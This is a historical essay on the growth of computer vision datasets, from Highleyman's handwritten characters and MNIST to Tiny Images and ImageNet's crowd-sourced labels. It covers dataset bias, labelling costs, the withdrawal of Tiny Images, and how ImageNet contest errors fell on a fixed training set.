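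The data was probably more to blame than the method. Each boundary had 145 adjustable numbers. If each person wrote every digit once, as in the shared collection, Highleyman had about 25 training examples of each digit, or 50 for each boundary. With so few examples, many different boundaries would separate the training digits perfectly, and there was no way to tell from the data which would do best on new handwriting. In the 1990s, researchers trained the same type of recogniser, which Bell Labs had declared unsuitable, on the 60,000 training digits of MNIST, and its error rate was 7.6% instead of 27%. MNIST's digits were also sharper, centred and uniform in size, so the extra examples don't account for the whole improvement.

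Sharing the data also showed that a method could do much worse on a different set of characters. Woody Bledsoe and Iben Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for a method that looked at small, random groups of squares and recorded which patterns of black and white each character tended to produce. Highleyman and Kamentsky repeated it on their own characters and got 19.6% (Orr and Kang, 2024, *AI as a Sport*). Bledsoe asked for the punched cards, trained on 40 of the writers and tested on the other ten, but still got about 60% wrong. This may have been the first time anyone divided a dataset that way.

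Bledsoe (1961) replied that more alphabets were needed to judge how well his method could read such variable writing. He suggested that good performance might take a thousand alphabets, while Highleyman had 50. Other laboratories then used the same cards. The error rates below, from Hardt and Recht, are for all 36 characters.

| Who or what read the characters | Error |
|---|---|
| Bledsoe's method | about 60% |
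| Copying the label of the most similar training character | 47.5% |
| Chow, at Burroughs | 41.7% |
| Munson, Duda and Hart, at the Stanford Research Institute | 31.7% |
| People | 15.7% |

The data was the same in every row, so better methods clearly helped. The Stanford group did ten points better than Chow, partly by giving its program 84 simple edge measurements instead of raw squares. On digits alone, the program reached 12% error. But even people misread nearly one character in six, because a 12-by-12 grid loses too much detail.

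The Stanford group concluded that useful results would need hundreds or even thousands of samples of each character, on a grid of at least 20 by 20 and ideally about 30 by 30. MNIST eventually had about 6,000 training samples of each digit at 28 by 28, so the group had accurately described the dataset the field needed about 25 years before anyone built it.

Nobody seems to have been in a hurry to build larger datasets. Highleyman offered copies of his data to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage, but fewer than twenty may ever have existed, and by 1963 he had left the field. Companies that could control what characters looked like also didn't need thousands of examples of how they varied. *Experiments in the recognition of hand-printed text* (Munson, 1968) notes that reading machine-printed characters had become a commercial reality after banks introduced a tightly controlled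 magnetic typeface.

### Photographs of faces

In 1964, Bledsoe moved on to recognizing faces, working at a small company in Palo Alto with money from an intelligence agency. An operator used an electronic pen to mark points on each photograph, such as the pupils and the corners of the eyes. A computer then calculated 20 distances from these points, corrected them for the tilt of the head, and looked for the stored photograph with the most similar distances.

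An operator could mark about 40 photographs an hour. Later experiments at the Stanford Research Institute used more than 2,000, which would have taken about 50 hours to mark. (The sponsor allowed little publication, so the number of photographs comes from later accounts of the project.) The photographs were mainly a gallery for the computer to search. Bledsoe had chosen the 20 distances himself, and the computer didn't learn better ones as the gallery grew.

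Takeo Kanade's 1973 thesis at Kyoto University described a program that found the eyes, nose, mouth and chin without a human operator. It reduced the photograph to black and white, counted the dark pixels in narrow strips, and used the counts to estimate where each feature was. When a later step failed, the program reran an earlier one with different settings. Kanade tested the program on more than 800 photographs, but he tested recognition on only 20 people, with two photographs of each, one to store and one to identify. The program identified 15 of the 20 correctly.

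Kanade's 800 faces show that one researcher could process hundreds of photographs in the early 1970s. But he wrote the rules himself and used the pictures to test them, and a few hundred pictures are plenty for that.

### Roads, turntables and faces again

In the late 1980s, researchers took up back-propagation, an efficient way to calculate the corrections to all of a network's parameters at once. Programs could then improve by learning directly from images.

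In 1989, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described an early success, a network called ALVINN that steered a van. Its input was a camera picture of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarser one from a laser range finder, and its output was one of 45 steering directions. He trained it on 1,200 pictures of roads, using each 40 times, for a total of 48,000 counting repeats. On new pictures, it steered within two positions of the correct direction about 90% of the time. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through trees on the campus, at half a metre per second.

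In 1989 Pomerleau explained that he had generated the 1,200 roads with a computer because a network needs to see roads in many conditions, and real pictures of them all would have been difficult to collect. Changing the camera's tilt would also have meant collecting them again. Two years later, ALVINN learned from a person driving the van for about five minutes. The program made 14 shifted and rotated copies of each camera picture, which taught the network how to recover from mistakes that a competent driver doesn't make.

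Collecting real photographs took longer. The US Department of Defense paid for the FERET collection, which researchers at George Mason University and the Army Research Laboratory built to test different face-recognition programs on the same images. They held 15 photography sessions between August 1993 and July 1996 and collected 14,126 images of 1,199 people. In the tests of 1996 and 1997, the best program identified 96% of people from a second photograph taken in the same session. When the second photograph was taken at least a year later, the best result was 52%. Taking all the pictures on one day would have been far cheaper, but it would have hidden this weakness.

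COIL-100 is a good example of a dataset whose images were easy to produce. In 1996 Sameer Nene, Shree Nayar and Hiroshi Murase of Columbia University put 100 household objects on a motorised turntable, one at a time, against a black background. The camera took a picture every five degrees, which gave 72 per object and 7,200 in total. Their recognition system took one day to learn the 100 objects. In a controlled test it identified all of them correctly and estimated the direction each one faced to within about two degrees on average. But two views five degrees apart are almost the same picture, and the system only had to recognise objects it had already seen. COIL-100 had half as many images as FERET, but they showed only 100 different objects, with no variation in background.

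Paul Viola and Michael Jones trained their 2001 face detector on faces from the web. It finds where the faces in a picture are but doesn't identify them. It slides a small window across the picture and compares the total brightness of neighbouring rectangles within the window, since the eyes, for example, are usually darker than the cheeks. A window of 24 by 24 pixels allows about 180,000 such comparisons. Training selected around 6,000 useful ones and arranged them in 38 stages, so that the first few comparisons could reject most windows and only the difficult ones would reach the later stages.

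They trained it on 4,916 hand-marked faces, a mirror image of each, and 9,544 pictures that someone had checked to confirm they contained no faces. The detector processed about 15 small pictures a second on an ordinary desktop processor. On a standard test of 130 pictures containing 507 faces, it found 91.4% of the faces, with 50 false alarms.

The size of this dataset depends on what one counts. It had 4,916 faces and about 14,500 images in all. The images without faces also contained around 350 million possible windows, any of which could serve as an example of a non-face. A record of dataset sizes could include any of these numbers, and the largest is about 70,000 times the smallest.

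### From 1,200 digits to 60,000

Growth is easiest to follow in datasets of handwritten digits, because the task hardly changed. Almost thirty years after Highleyman, Bell Labs was still collecting digits by asking people to write them. *Little 1200* describes a set that Isabelle Guyon and Wayne Hubbard made there in 1988. Twelve people each wrote the ten digits ten times, and the scanner stored each digit as a 16-by-16 black-and-white image. The resulting set of 1,200 images had more digits than Highleyman's but fewer characters in total.

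The mail already held a much larger supply of images. Between 1986 and 1996, Bell Labs curated thousands of handwritten digits that the US Postal Service had assembled, Law writes in *Bell Labs and the 'neural' network, 1986–1996*. The resulting public collection has 9,298 digits, 7,291 of them for training. Some are so badly written that people can't read them.

MNIST came from another government collection. NIST intended digits written by about two thousand Census Bureau employees for training and digits written by five hundred high school students for testing. A program could therefore fail the test simply because the students wrote differently from the employees. Chris Burges, Corinna Cortes and Yann LeCun mixed the two groups, then scaled and centred the digits. They made 60,000 for training and another 60,000 for testing, but released only 10,000 of the test digits. *Cold Case* (2019)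 reconstructs the missing 50,000.

In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) tested whether more data would help by training a network called LeNet-5 on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits from MNIST. The results suggested that more data would improve it further. They had no more digits, so they used a program to make 540,000 distorted copies by randomly shifting, stretching, squeezing and slanting the originals. Training on all 600,000 images reduced the error from 0.95% to 0.8%.

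Both runs trained LeNet-5 on 1.2 million images, counting repeats. The first run used each original 20 times, while the second used each image only twice, so the gain came from variety rather than extra computing. The gain was small, at 15 fewer mistakes on 10,000 test digits. Hardt and Recht reproduce LeCun's list of results from 1999, which shows the effect of distorted copies on other networks too.

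| Network | Error, original digits | Error, with distorted copies |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 300 hidden units | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Two layers, 1,000 hidden units | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| Three layers, 300 + 100 hidden units | 3.05% | 2.5% |
| Three layers, 500 + 150 hidden units | 2.95% | 2.45% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% | 0.8% |

The distorted copies removed between 16% and 23% of the errors in every case. Changing the method removed many more. LeNet-5, trained without any copies, made about a fifth as many errors as the first network in the table. It applies the same small detectors everywhere in the picture, so it doesn't have to learn to recognize the same stroke separately on the left and on the right. Even straightening slanted digits before training helped the first network more than the copies did, cutting its error from 4.7% to 1.6%.

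Distorted copies are also poor substitutes for new handwriting, because shifting and slanting a 4 doesn't show the network the unusual ways other people write a 4. If we counted the copies as ordinary images and assumed no error floor, LeNet-5's improvement would imply a scaling exponent of only about 0.07. Hestness and colleagues found a much higher exponent, 0.31, for ImageNet networks, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

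The digit readers were still useful. LeCun and colleagues report that a cheque-reading system based on their networks was processing several million cheques a day. The system needed extra components to separate the digits before reading them, a step MNIST leaves out. In *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, Wagstaff (2025) combined NIST digits by the same writer into realistic numbers, such as ZIP codes and cheque amounts, and found that programs that do well on single digits may still do badly on these numbers.

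### Why the collections stayed small

The table lists the collections by date. Where a count includes test images, it says so.

| Date | Collection | Images | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Kirsch | 1 | A family photograph |
| about 1960 | Highleyman and Kamentsky | 1,800, including test | 50 volunteers |
| 1960s | Bledsoe's faces | over 2,000 | Photographs marked by hand |
| 1973 | Kanade | over 800, mostly for testing | Photographs of faces |
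| 1988 | Guyon and Hubbard | 1,200 | 12 writers |
| 1989 | ALVINN | 1,200 | Computer-generated roads |
| about 1989 | Postal digits | 9,298, including test | Mail |
| 1990s | MNIST | 70,000, including test | NIST's collection |
| 1993–1996 | FERET | 14,126 | 15 photography sessions |
| 1996 | COIL-100 | 7,200 | A turntable |
| 2001 | Viola and Jones | 4,916 faces and 9,544 other pictures | Faces from the web |

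Researchers at the time disagreed about what was holding them back. Those who worked on blocks thought it was a lack of knowledge. Mackworth says that choosing which stored model to apply to which lines is perhaps the archetypal problem of artificial intelligence. Bledsoe and the Stanford group wanted more data. Highleyman, looking back, blames a lack of computing and of reliable algorithms and doesn't mention the number of samples. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, argued in the 1970s that computers were far too slow.

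The choice of method almost entirely explains why the work on blocks used so few pictures. Roberts had no use for a thousand photographs, and the same is largely true of Kanade.

For handwriting, it is possible to check roughly how much computing would have mattered. The IBM 7090 at Bell Labs could do something like 100,000 arithmetic operations a second. Suppose Highleyman had had 60,000 training digits on his 12-by-12 grid. Each digit would affect nine of his 45 boundaries, or 1,305 adjustable numbers, at about four operations each. One pass through the whole collection would come to around 310 million operations, which is a little under an hour. Even with a generous allowance for overheads and repeated passes, the machine could have handled a collection hundreds of times larger than his. (He says he could get no time on it, but that is a matter of who was allowed to use the computer.)

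LeNet-5 has about 340,000 connections, and training it on 1.2 million images takes roughly 2.5 trillion operations. The 7090 would have needed about 280 days of exclusive use to do this. In the 1990s it took two or three days on one processor of a large server. Faster computers were therefore essential to the best results of the period, but slow computers weren't what kept Highleyman's collection at 1,800 characters.

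Datasets stayed small mostly because getting labelled pictures into a computer took a lot of labour, and no method would obviously have made the effort worthwhile. Photographs and handwriting were never scarce. Even in the 1990s, researchers who had to organise the writing or photography themselves got between about a thousand and fifteen thousand images. MNIST was much larger because NIST had already collected the digits. By then computing power had also become a limit, since training on 60,000 digits could take weeks.

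Growth of this kind is very hard to forecast. From Highleyman's 1,800 characters to MNIST's 70,000 digits, datasets grew by an average of about 0.05 orders of magnitude a year, roughly half the later rate for vision datasets. But a forecaster at Bell Labs in 1988 would have seen a collection of 1,800 from around 1960 and a new one of 1,200, and would reasonably have predicted no growth, although within about six years the laboratory was training on 60,000.

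## 2004 to 2011: web photographs labelled by paid crowds

In the 1990s the FERET researchers spent three years photographing faces. Ten years later, anyone could type a word into an image search engine and immediately get several hundred pictures. Digital cameras and photo-sharing sites had created an enormous supply of online photographs. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) cites estimates of more than 3 billion on Flickr alone.

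Researchers could now find pictures with search engines instead of taking their own. But search engines of the time relied heavily on the words around a picture, and many results didn't show the thing searched for. Someone still had to check each picture, so labelling became the main cost of a dataset.

### Caltech-101 and PASCAL VOC

Fei-Fei Li, Rob Fergus and Pietro Perona released Caltech-101 in 2004. They chose 101 kinds of object, searched for each with Google and cleaned up the results by hand. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, put its size at about 9,000 images, or roughly 90 per category. The pictures were more varied than COIL-100's pictures of objects on a turntable, but most showed a single object in the middle of the frame, and nearly all the cars were shown from the side.

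PASCAL VOC (Visual Object Classes) was a yearly contest that began in 2005 and eventually had about 30,000 images. It covered only 20 kinds of object, but the photographs were more cluttered, and annotators drew a box around each object instead of just confirming that a word matched the picture. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) describes it as a reaction against lax testing. When researchers test on the same pictures for years, their methods adapt to the quirks of those pictures. PASCAL's organisers changed the dataset regularly until 2007. From 2008 they kept the test answers secret and limited how often a team could submit. Even so, a statistical test found no significant difference between the top eight methods in 2010.

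Other groups tried to get labels without paying for them. LabelMe relied on researchers and volunteers, who outlined the objects in about 30,000 images. The ESP game showed the same picture to two players and rewarded them for typing the same word. Players labelled millions of images, but they hurried and typed "bird" rather than "sparrow". Some labels were also ambiguous, since "bank" could mean a riverside or a business. Only 60,000 of the game's images were publicly available.

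### 80 Million Tiny Images

*80 million tiny images* (Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, 2008) skipped the checking. A program sent every non-abstract noun in WordNet to seven search engines and saved the images they returned. WordNet is a database that arranges English words in a tree, from general terms such as "animal" down to specific ones such as "yellowfin tuna". The program downloaded 97 million images in eight months. Removing blank images and repeats under the same word left 79,302,017 images for 75,062 nouns. Repeats under different words stayed in, so the number of different images is somewhat lower.

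The program shrank every picture to 32 by 32 pixels, and the whole collection fitted on one hard disk. Torralba and colleagues had first checked how much people could see at that size. Volunteers sorted photographs into 15 types of scene, such as kitchen, forest or street, and got more than 80% right with 32-by-32 colour pictures, about 7% worse than at 256 by 256.

The labels were weak because each was simply the word used in the search. In a hand-checked sample from the first 250 results for each word, accuracy settled at about 44% after the hundredth result. Deng and colleagues thought only 10–25% of the images in the collection were clean. The sample left out later search results, which are usually worse, and this may explain part of the gap.

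Torralba and colleagues wanted to know how many images a very simple recognition method would need. Their program recognised a new picture by finding similar ones, much like the label-copying method once tried on Highleyman's characters. It picked 16,000 candidates with a rough comparison of pixels, then compared those more finely, allowing for mirror images, changes of position and size, and small shifts of individual pixels. Each of the 80 closest pictures counted as a vote for its own label and for every broader term above it in WordNet. A picture labelled "chemist", for example, also counted towards "scientist" and "person". Votes from wrong labels tended to scatter across the WordNet tree, while votes from correct ones added up at the broader terms.

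They ran this with random subsets as small as 7,900 images and with the full 79 million, and tested it on 1,125 pictures from the collection. The score was the probability that the program would rank a picture containing the object above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Scores rose only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images, so each similar gain took several times more data than the last. With all 79 million images, the score was 0.87 for people, 0.85 for cars and 0.70 for birds and flowers. On a separate set of search results for "person", the method did about as well as a Viola–Jones face detector, even though the detector used the full-size photographs.

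Torralba and colleagues also made a forecast by extending the line to 2 billion images, their estimate of what Google's image search held. They had measured the trend over four orders of magnitude and extended it by another 1.4, which is fairly cautious by the standards of later forecasts. But the test pictures came from the same collection as the stored ones, and some had copies filed under other words, so the largest set may have looked better than it was. The trend for common objects is also a poor guide to rare ones. People made up 29% of the objects marked in a sample of the collection, and most kinds of object hardly appeared. They concluded that many categories would have very few examples in even the largest collections, and that recognising them would take more sophisticated methods.

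### How ImageNet was made

Fei-Fei Li, by then at Princeton, wanted a dataset with the range of Tiny Images and the accuracy of Caltech-101. In *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (Li and Krishna, 2022), she recalls that focusing on data was fairly contrarian, because most of the field was working on algorithms.

Her team took its categories from WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun "synsets", which are groups of synonyms that share one meaning. A riverbank and a financial bank belong to different synsets, so the ambiguity in the ESP game didn't arise. For each synset, the team then did the following:

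1. It searched several engines for every synonym. An engine would return at most about a thousand pictures per search, so the team added words from broader categories when they appeared in the definition. For "whippet", it also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound".
2. It translated the searches into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, which brought in different pictures.
3. It removed duplicates within the synset, which left more than 10,000 candidates on average.
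4. It put the candidates on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers saw a definition with a link to Wikipedia and marked the pictures that contained the object, including those where it was partly hidden or surrounded by clutter.
5. It collected votes on each picture from different workers until it was confident enough of the answer.

Some categories need more votes than others, because almost anyone can recognise a cat but many people can't tell a Burmese cat from other breeds. For each synset, the team therefore began with a random sample of pictures and got at least ten votes on each. It used these votes to calculate how likely a picture was to belong to the synset, given any combination of votes.

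| Votes so far | Probability that it shows a cat | Probability that it shows a Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 85% | 69% |
| 2 yes | 97% | 83% |
| 3 yes | 99% | 90% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 85% | 68% |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 46% | 49% |
| 2 no | 2% | 12% |

The remaining pictures went to workers until the probability reached a set threshold. If the threshold were 95%, two yes votes would be enough to accept a picture of a cat, but even three wouldn't be enough for a Burmese cat. A no vote roughly cancels a yes. If workers couldn't agree on any picture in a synset, the team took this as a sign that the category was hard to illustrate.

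A separate group of people then checked 80 synsets and found that an average of 99.7% of the pictures in each were correct. This figure measures how few wrong pictures got in, but not how many good ones the workers rejected. It also doesn't show whether one label is enough for a picture, which matters because many photographs contain several objects.

### What the labels cost

The team began with Princeton undergraduates but soon realised that such a small group would take far too long. In *Where have we been?*, Li and Deng (2017) estimate the work involved by assuming 40,000 synsets, 10,000 candidate images for each, three checks per candidate and a speed of two images a second. That makes 1.2 billion checks, which would take one person 600 million seconds, or 19 years of nonstop work. At 2,000 working hours a year, it would take about 83 years. At a hypothetical wage of $10 an hour, it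 would cost about $1.7 million.

Mechanical Turk gave the team about 50,000 workers in 167 countries, according to Li and Krishna. If they had shared those 1.2 billion checks equally, each would have worked for a little over three hours. History of Data Science's *ImageNet* says the collection had no images in July 2008, 3 million by December and more than 11 million by April 2010. (Li and Krishna date the labelling to 2007–2009, so the exact timing is uncertain.)

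The saving in time is clearer than the saving in money, because Deng and colleagues don't report what they paid. A student paid $10 an hour who checked two pictures a second would cost about 0.14 cents per picture. A one-cent task on Mechanical Turk would have to include more than seven pictures to be cheaper. Nobody keeps up that speed for long, so the crowd was probably cheaper, but its main advantage was that thousands of people could work at once.

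Most of the work went into pictures that the team threw away. With 10,000 candidates for each of the 5,247 synsets in the 2009 release, workers would have looked at about 52 million pictures to find the 3.2 million that were kept, about one in sixteen. At three votes per candidate, that is nearly 50 judgements for each image kept. A forecast of labelling costs that allowed for one judgement per image would have been far too low.

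### Three sizes of ImageNet

In 2009 the ImageNet team expected to reach 50 million images within two years. The dataset stopped at about 14 million (Li and Krishna say 15 million). "ImageNet" can mean the first release, this full collection, or the smaller training set for the contest that ran from 2010 to 2017.

| Dataset | Images | Categories | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101, 2004 | about 9,000 | 101 | Searches, cleaned by hand |
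| PASCAL VOC, from 2005 | about 30,000 | 20 | Annotators |
| Tiny Images, 2008 | 79.3 million | 75,062 | Search words, unchecked |
| ImageNet, 2009 release | 3.2 million | 5,247 | Votes by paid workers |
| ImageNet, full collection | about 14 million | 21,841 | Votes by paid workers |
| ImageNet, contest subset | about 1.2 million | 1,000 | Votes by paid workers |

People often say "ImageNet" when they mean only the contest subset. A historical record that listed 14 million images for a model trained on that subset would overstate the size of the training set more than tenfold.

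The methods of the time could not classify the full collection accurately. In 2010 members of the ImageNet team tested four standard methods on 9 million images in about 10,000 categories. The best method reached 6.4% accuracy, which is hundreds of times better than guessing but too low to be useful for much.

Datasets grew far faster in this period than before or since. From Caltech-101 to ImageNet's 11 million images in April 2010, those with human-checked labels grew by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, ten times the rate between Highleyman and MNIST. A forecaster who extended the older trend in 2004 would have expected datasets to double by 2010, while one who extended the new trend in 2010 would have predicted 11 trillion images by 2022, thousands of times more than the largest training set actually had. Web search and crowd labelling each removed an obstacle that could only be removed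 once, so there was little reason to expect the same rate to continue.

### The argument for more data

In March 2009, the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. Their main evidence came from language. Google had released word counts from a trillion words of unfiltered web text. The text was full of spelling mistakes and other errors, but it was a million times larger than the carefully annotated collection that one of them had used as a student. Translation programs of the time worked mostly by memorising phrases, and added general rules only where these worked better than the memorised phrases.

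Halevy and colleagues gave one example from vision, a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removes an unwanted car or person from a photograph and fills the hole with part of another picture. The program did poorly when it had thousands of photographs to choose from, but quite well when it had millions. Halevy and colleagues suggested that many tasks have a similar threshold. The number of possible photographs is enormous, but people only care about a limited number of distinctions, so a billion or so examples may cover nearly all of them.

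That argument works well for tasks where the answers come with the data. Professional translators produce documents in two languages anyway, and a program that fills holes in photographs needs no labels and can choose any filling that looks right. But web pages rarely supply a reliable name for the object in a photograph. Halevy and colleagues advised researchers to use existing data instead of hoping for annotations. Tiny Images took this approach, but ImageNet collected new annotations.

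Deng and colleagues compared the two approaches on photographs of 16 kinds of mammal. They first applied the Tiny Images method to their uncleaned search results, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Switching to the cleaned pictures improved recognition, and a better method, which compared detailed patches of the full-size pictures, improved it much more. Over this range, the better method and sharper pictures helped more than extra thumbnails, since the better method with only 100 images per category beat the simple one with the entire collection. The better method improved further when it could use more than 100.

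### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Torralba, who had helped make Tiny Images, soon questioned whether images from different datasets were equally useful. He and Efros took 1,000 pictures from each of 12 datasets and trained a program to identify which dataset a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. Even with only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The cars differed between datasets. For example, ImageNet had a lot of racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe.

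They then trained a car recogniser on each of six datasets and tested each recogniser on all six. Each one trained on 500 pictures with cars and 2,000 without, so differences in dataset size can't explain the results. The scores below are average precision, which is 100 if the recogniser ranks every picture with a car above every picture without one.

| Trained on | Score on its own test | Average on the other five | Drop |
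|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 30% |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 28% |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 32.6 | 7% |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 40% |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 73% |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 61% |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 | 48% |

Caltech-101 looks nearly solved in the first column, but the recogniser trained on it was poor at finding cars in the other datasets. The percentages reflect both dataset bias and the difficulty of the tests. PASCAL's drop is small partly because its own test is hard. Recognisers of people trained on PASCAL or ImageNet scored higher on the other datasets than on their own, because some of the others were very easy.

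Torralba and Efros blame several kinds of bias. Search engines return some kinds of pictures more often than others. Photographers favour certain views, and nearly all the mugs in a Google search had their handles on the right. People also label the same thing differently, for example as "grass" or "lawn". Finally, a dataset may have too little variety in its pictures without the object. If all the boats in a dataset are on water and no other pictures show water, a program can learn to recognise water instead of boats.

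They also calculated how much a training example from one dataset was worth on another dataset's test. On PASCAL's car test, a LabelMe car was worth 0.26 PASCAL cars, an ImageNet car was worth 0.40, and a Caltech-101 car was worth nothing. Someone with 1,250 PASCAL cars who wanted a modest improvement would need roughly 50,000 cars from LabelMe.

A discount of 0.26 cancels about six and a half years of dataset growth at 0.09 orders of magnitude a year. If the discount stayed constant, it would shift the scaling curve without changing how fast error falls as the dataset grows. But datasets usually grow by taking in new sources, which changes the average value of an image as well as the number of images. The exact rates aren't reliable for modern models, because they come from small experiments with hand-designed measurements of edges. However, *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) still called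 dataset bias an open problem after researchers had turned to deep networks.

### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

Tiny Images had been available for 12 years when Prabhu and Birhane became the first to audit its labels, in 2020. They found racist and sexist slurs among the categories, with photographs of people filed under them. The slurs came from WordNet, and because the program had searched for every noun automatically, nobody had needed to look at the list. After the press reported the findings, the dataset's creators withdrew it and asked other researchers to delete their copies. Checking all the pictures would have taken one person 15 months without a break, at two pictures a second.

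ImageNet used the same dictionary and had some of the same problems, despite its human checks. Workers judged whether a picture matched a category, not whether the category should exist. Members of the ImageNet team later reviewed its 2,832 categories of people and concluded that only 158 should stay.

Prabhu and Birhane's other main objection is about consent, which deleting words doesn't address. Torralba and colleagues had reported that 23% of their images, about 18 million pictures, contained people, none of whom had agreed to be in the dataset. Prabhu and Birhane also found pictures in ImageNet taken secretly on beaches, and could identify some of the women in them with a commercial reverse image search. Some later datasets used only photographs with a Creative Commons licence, which allows reuse. But the licence covers the photographer's copyright, and the people pictured may not have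 agreed to anything. Prabhu and Birhane also describe the crowd workers who label images as underpaid and undervalued.

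## 2012 to 2016: a fixed dataset, faster chips and falling error

The yearly ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, gave every team about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Programs could make five guesses about each test picture and were scored by top-5 error, the share of pictures whose correct label was not among the five. The first two winners relied on hand-designed measurements of the pictures, and the winning error fell only from 28.2% to 25.8%. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won with 16.4%, using a neural network now known as AlexNet. The runner-up had 26.2%.

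By 2017 the winning error had fallen to 2.25%, though the training set had hardly changed. Growth in data therefore can't explain the improvement, which makes these years unusually useful for forecasting.

### How AlexNet works

AlexNet is a convolutional network, like the LeNet-5 digit reader of the 1990s, which means that it applies the same small detectors all over the picture. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe eight layers of adjustable numbers. A picture goes through them like this:

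1. The first layer has 96 detectors, each covering a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. A detector multiplies the patch's 363 values by 363 adjustable weights and adds up the results. The total is high if the patch resembles the detector's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The detector then moves four pixels along and repeats the sum.
2. The network replaces negative totals with zero. After some layers, it also keeps only the highest total in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid.
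3. Four more convolutional layers apply detectors to the output of the layer before, so they can respond to combinations of simpler patterns.
4. Three final layers combine the values from the whole picture into 1,000 scores, one per category.

Training sets all the weights, so nobody designs the patterns. Sharing detectors keeps the number of weights down. A unit connected to every pixel value in the picture would need 150,528 weights of its own instead of 363.

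AlexNet still had 60 million parameters, nearly all of them in the last three layers. A label that picks one category out of 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information, so all the labels in the training set held about 13 million bits. A network with so many parameters per label can memorise its training pictures and do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. Krizhevsky and colleagues reduced this by training on random crops and mirror images, and by switching off a random half of the units in two layers at each training step. Without the crops, they would have had to use a much smaller network, even with 1.2 million photographs.

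They trained it on two GTX 580 graphics chips, which Nvidia sold to video game players. Graphics chips do many simple calculations at once, as sliding detectors across a picture requires. Each chip could do about 1.6 trillion operations a second, eight times as many as an ordinary four-core processor of the time, according to *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, part of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning. Training went through the photographs about 90 times, or roughly 108 million images counting repeats. It took five to six days and would have taken well over a month on the ordinary processor.

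The textbook estimates AlexNet's training compute at 6.5 × 10^17 operations, and Epoch AI estimates it at 4.7 × 10^17. On the lower figure, training AlexNet took nearly 200,000 times as much computing as training LeNet-5 on MNIST, with only 21 times as many images. Computing requirements rose much faster than the number of images because photographs are larger than digits and need a larger network. Memory also limited the network's size. Each chip had only 3 gigabytes, so Krizhevsky and colleagues had to split the network across two.

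### What extra images added

AlexNet's often-quoted winning error of 15.3%, the figure in the paper's summary, came from an entry that used extra training images from the full ImageNet collection of about 15 million. With only the contest's images, the error was 16.4%, so using about 12 times as many images came with a drop of 1.1 percentage points. The extra images account for slightly less than that drop, because the 15.3% entry also averaged the answers of seven networks instead of five.

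Two other teams entered the contest both with and without outside data. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists the results.

| Team | Contest images only | With outside data |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 16.4% | 15.3% |
| Clarifai, 2013 | 11.7% | 11.2% |
| Orange, 2014 | 15.2% | 14.8% |

These gains are far smaller than Hestness and colleagues' scaling curve would suggest. With their exponent of 0.49 and no error floor, 12 times as many images would have cut AlexNet's error to about 5%. But their curve describes adding pictures of the same categories, and most of the extra ImageNet pictures showed things that weren't in the contest. A network can learn something about edges and scales from a picture of an unlisted kind of fish, but that doesn't help it much in telling two breeds of terrier apart.

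### The winning errors

Russakovsky and colleagues organised the contest and report its results up to 2014. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the errors for 2015 and 2017, and the 2016 figure comes from the contest's published results. All errors below are for entries that used only the contest's training images.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and University of Illinois | 28.2% | 1.26 million |
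| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 1.23 million |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 1.28 million |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 1.28 million |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 1.28 million |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 1.28 million |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 1.28 million |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 1.28 million |

The organisers replaced 321 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, when they added many breeds of dog, so the first three rows aren't exactly comparable. But Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained and tested AlexNet on the 2010 contest's data and got an error rate of 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for that year's winner. The big drop in 2012 therefore had little to do with the change of categories.

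This series would have been hard to forecast. The error fell by about 9% between 2010 and 2011, and at that rate it would still have been 15% in 2017. A forecast made in 2015 from the much faster fall since 2012 would have predicted 1.3% for 2017, which was too low. A forecast based on dataset size alone would have done worst, because it would have predicted no improvement after 2012.

### What a fixed dataset can show

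The fall from 16.4% to 2.25% shows that better methods and more computing can greatly improve accuracy without new images. With Hestness and colleagues' exponent, and again assuming no floor on error, reaching ResNet's 3.57% through data alone would have taken about 22 times as many images as AlexNet had. Vision datasets usually grow by 0.09 orders of magnitude a year, so that increase would take about 15 years, while the contest's teams reached 3.57% in three.

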